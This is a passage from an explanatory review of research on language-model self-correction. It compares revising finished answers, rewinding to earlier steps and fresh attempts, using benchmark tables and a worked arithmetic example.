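| GPT-4, GSM8K mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without the reference answers, revision lowered accuracy in every row. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its drop on GSM8K amounts to 13 questions.

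Accuracy in the last column could not have fallen, because the model revised only wrong answers. Under that rule, even random guessing would raise the score and look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option, twice if necessary, would fix half of its errors on average. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% it actually reached.

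Huang and colleagues had two further objections to earlier results. The first was that some methods needed many responses from the model. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers, they reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. The second was that some first prompts were weak. One Self-Refine task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt did not clearly say that all of them had to appear. In a rerun, revision raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%, with seven calls to the model. A clearer first prompt gave 81.8% in a single call, and revising that text lowered the share to 75.1%.

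### Training a model to correct itself

A year later, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) presented SCoRe, a way to train a model's second attempt directly. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, with the share of all problems that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

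| Version | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Fine-tuned on wrong and right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

SCoRe mainly taught the model to leave correct answers alone. The trained model fixed only slightly more wrong answers than the untrained one, although it also had fewer to fix. Revising lowered the score by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward, which accounts for the headline improvement of 15.6 points.

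Fine-tuning on recorded corrections failed in two ways. Some models learned to repeat their first answer with few or no changes. Others got better at correcting the recorded mistakes but worse at correcting their own. The reset models similarly abandoned planted openings more readily than ones they had written. SCoRe therefore trains on the model's own attempts. Its first stage rewards a better second answer while keeping the first close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first. Without the bonus, the gain from revising fell from 4.4 points to 2.6.

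After this training, revision also made good use of extra computation. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent answers gained 7.4 points, while 16 answers revised once each gained 10.5. The comparison matches the number of solutions, but a revision takes more computation because the model must also read the draft. A later method, S²R, trains both checking and correcting, with signals from individual steps as well as final answers, according to *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026).

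### Newer models, and what else the tokens could buy

Newer models often improve their answers when they revise without help. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five of them. The clearest gains came on SAT problems, the kind of logic puzzle that Phua and colleagues used. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong.

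Revision seems to help more when an answer is easy to check, as a SAT answer is. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku changed 12.75% of the answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Across 23 kinds of task in BBEH, the average gain was larger where answers were easier to check, ranging from +16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles to −4.3 on film recommendations.

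So the claim in Huang and colleagues' title no longer holds, but their objections about compute and prompts still apply. Stav and colleagues compared a single first answer with a revised answer that took two or three calls. Their SAT revision prompt also told the model to check every condition in turn, an instruction that was missing from the first prompt.

Revision does less well in tests with matched computation budgets. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) let a model revise a draft until a revision left it unchanged, then used the remaining computation for a new draft and took a vote at the end. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, returned 49% of drafts unchanged on the first revision and rarely changed its answer after four. Revision made individual drafts 0.5 to 2.4 points more accurate but left enough computation for only about a sixth as many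 votes. At the largest budget, the method tied with plain majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and lost on the other two, by up to 7.3 points.

A model can use the same computation to reason longer before answering instead of checking its answer afterwards. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) compares the two approaches and finds that reasoning longer first is more efficient on mathematics.

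In code, leaving a failed draft in the context can make the next attempt worse. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compares repairing a failed program with writing a new one from scratch, for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Showing the model the failed program without useful feedback lowered the success rate by 6.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.9 at 3 billion. Adding real error messages made no significant difference. At 7 billion, the best repair method scored 0.8 points higher than starting over, which could be chance, and generated 2.5 times as many tokens. These results fit Sinha and colleagues' finding that errors in the context lead to more errors. They support deleting the failed text, though the fresh attempts here discarded the good lines too.

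### Finding the wrong step and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, combined the two approaches by rewinding after the answer was complete. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of problem, such as sorting words and multi-step arithmetic, and marked the first wrong step in each. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on where the errors were.

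Models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of five, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none 39.8% of the time when it judged a whole solution at once, and 52.9% when it judged one step at a time, given only the text up to that step. Seeing the whole solution was no advantage here. But most of these solutions contained a mistake, which favours the step-by-step method because it has more chances to report one.

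The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the wrong step. The software kept everything before that step and sampled up to eight replacements, stopping when one differed from the original. The model then finished the solution with greedy decoding. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure from a random step.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true step | Wrong answers fixed, random step | Right answers lost, true step |
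|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Using the mistake's true location roughly doubled the number of repairs on the first four tasks. It more than tripled the number on the brackets task, where the solutions were longest and a random step was least likely to be the one with the mistake. Even then, most wrong answers remained wrong.

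Rewinding lost some right answers because a solution can contain a mistake and still end correctly. Whether it improves accuracy overall therefore depends on how often the model was right to begin with. On the shuffled objects task, rewinding fixed 43.9% of wrong answers and lost 6.7% of right ones, so it gives a net gain only if less than about 87% of the first answers are right. This estimate is rough because the 6.7% is based on only 45 right answers.

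Tyen and colleagues also simulated locators that were sometimes wrong. On most tasks, a locator had to be right about 60% to 70% of the time before revision fixed a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoiled of the right ones. For each of the five tasks, they also trained a small classifier on the other four. It located mistakes better than a prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy ranged from 6% to 38%, well below the 60% to 70% needed.

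Newer models still have trouble finding errors in harder material. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 237 physics solutions written by frontier models. On the 107 solutions that contained an error, the models named the first false step 26% of the time on average, or 38% when told the correct final answer. Part of the difficulty is that which step counts as the first error is less clear than in word sorting. In a pilot, pairs of human annotators picked the same step only 43% of the time.

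Rewinding to a point before the error discards some good text but still removes the error, whereas rewinding to a point after it leaves the error in place. When the models were not given the correct answer, they flagged a step too early in 15% of the faulty solutions and too late in 21%, and they produced no usable flag in 38%. Rewinding to the flagged step would have removed the first error in about 41% of cases. When the models were given the correct answer, this rose only to about 49%, because many of the additional flags came too late.

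Tool-using agents show a similar gap. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash Preview judged single steps correctly 81.6% of the time but found the first error in only 65.8% of runs. One reason is that the first visible inconsistency may come well after its source, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which trains models by returning them to earlier steps, therefore tells the model that its answer is wrong and asks for the step that caused the failure, "not just the symptom".

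### One wrong solution, four repairs

A problem that Huang and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5 shows the differences. Christina is planning a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invited 16 friends, and bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5's solution had four steps:

1. 16 × 1/4 = 4 friends will not attend.
2. The number of invited guests is 16 − 4 = 12.
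3. 12 × 0.75 = 9 bags.
4. 9 × $2 = $18.

The right answer is 16 × 0.75 = 12 bags, or $24. Every calculation in the solution is correct, but step 2 wrongly describes the 12 people who will attend as the "invited guests", so step 3 subtracts the absent friends a second time.

The table assumes 40 tokens per step and an 80-token critique, and that each repair succeeds on the first try.

| | Rewind during the answer | Rewind after the answer | Revision | Fresh attempt |
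|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text available when the fault is found | Steps 1–2 | Steps 1–4 | Steps 1–4 | Steps 1–4 |
| Kept from the draft | Step 1 | Step 1 | Whatever the model copies | Nothing |
| Error in context on the second try | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tokens written | 200 | 280 | 400 | 320 |
| Already on the reader's screen, if streamed | Steps 1–2 | "$18" | "$18" | "$18" |

Rewinding early takes half as many tokens as revision, but it requires a check after every step, five in all, and the check on step 2 has to flag a phrase before it has caused an error. If the problem is flagged only at step 3 and the model rewinds to the start of that step, "invited guests" still equals 12, and the model will probably calculate 9 bags again.

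Revising a finished answer doesn't require knowing exactly where the error is. GPT-3.5's critique wrongly identified the error as the statement that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which is given in the problem. Its second attempt started again from 16 guests and still reached the correct answer of $24. A rewind guided by that critique could have gone to the wrong step.

### What a finished answer makes possible

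Some faults exist only in a complete text. An essay's last page can contradict its opening, or a report can omit something the user asked for, without any single sentence being wrong. A critic of the finished text can catch both. It can also run a program against its full set of tests, look up a claim with a search engine or redo a sum with a calculator. Huang and colleagues recommend such outside feedback, and they note that models judge tone and safety better than they judge their own reasoning.

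Revision is also easier to set up because it takes only ordinary prompts. It works with any chat service, so Stav and colleagues could test it on Claude and Gemini models without access to their weights. Rewinding needs software that can stop a model and resume from a chosen prefix, and many methods also need the token probabilities. The main drawback of revision is delay, since a service that hides its drafts cannot show the first word until the last round begins.

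Part of that delay is avoidable, because a revision usually repeats the beginning of the draft. Bilal and colleagues' software treats the old draft as a guess at the new one and checks it 32 tokens per pass until it reaches a token the model would write differently. Confirming an unchanged 512-token solution takes 17 passes instead of 513. After the first difference, the model writes the rest token by token. This is close to a rewind in which the revision prompt determines the return point, except that the old solution stays in the context. On part of MATH500, the method took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 for majority voting at the same accuracy.

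### Direct comparisons

Few studies compare revision with rewinding directly, and even fewer give both methods the same budget. The closest to such a comparison is Jiang and colleagues' equal-budget test of ROCODE on short Python tasks, in which rewinding beat repairing the finished program by about 25 percentage points. However, the test used CodeLlama 7B, an old model that may be unusually poor at repair.

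*REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test in mathematics. Its method writes an answer in up to 16 blocks. After each block, it tries ten times to improve the text by cutting it at a random point and regenerating the rest. It then makes one more cut. To place this cut, it starts at the token where the model was least certain, looks up to five tokens back for the sharpest rise in uncertainty, and moves to the nearest preceding punctuation mark or similar break. After every cut, it chooses between the old and new versions using a rule based mainly on the probability the model assigns to each.

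With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the scores were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer at low temperature | 66.8% |
| Self-Refine | 68.4% |
| Random cuts only | 72.6% |
| Best-of-10, by the model's own probabilities | 73.0% |
| REWIND | 77.6% |

REWIND also beat Self-Refine in the other 14 combinations of model and benchmark. But it used 9.26 times as many tokens as a single answer, and Self-Refine, which Ding and colleagues leave out of their comparison of token use, may have used far fewer. The fairer comparisons are with best-of-10, which uses a similar number of tokens, and with random cuts, which used 8.84 times as many as a single answer. The location of the cut also mattered, as an extra cut at a random point near the most uncertain token gave 75.2%, compared with 77.6% for the sharpest rise.

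Ding and colleagues also inspected the remaining failures by hand. In 7.6% of all problems, the model was confidently wrong, with no spike in uncertainty to mark the error. In another 14.8%, the method detected a problem, but the new text did not fix it. More of the failures therefore came after detection, whereas Tyen and colleagues found that locating the error was the main obstacle. However, a spike near an error doesn't prove that the cut removed the error's source, and this can't be checked against MATH500 because it doesn't label the first wrong step.

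Separate equal-budget results cannot establish whether rewinding works better than revising a finished answer. Tran and colleagues found that returning to old prefixes gave better accuracy on MATH500 than forward-only search for a similar number of tokens, most clearly between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens per problem. Bilal and colleagues found that revision at best matched voting on the same benchmark. But the two studies used different models, and only Tran and colleagues' method used a trained verifier to score steps, which may have contributed as much to rewinding's better results as the rewinds did.
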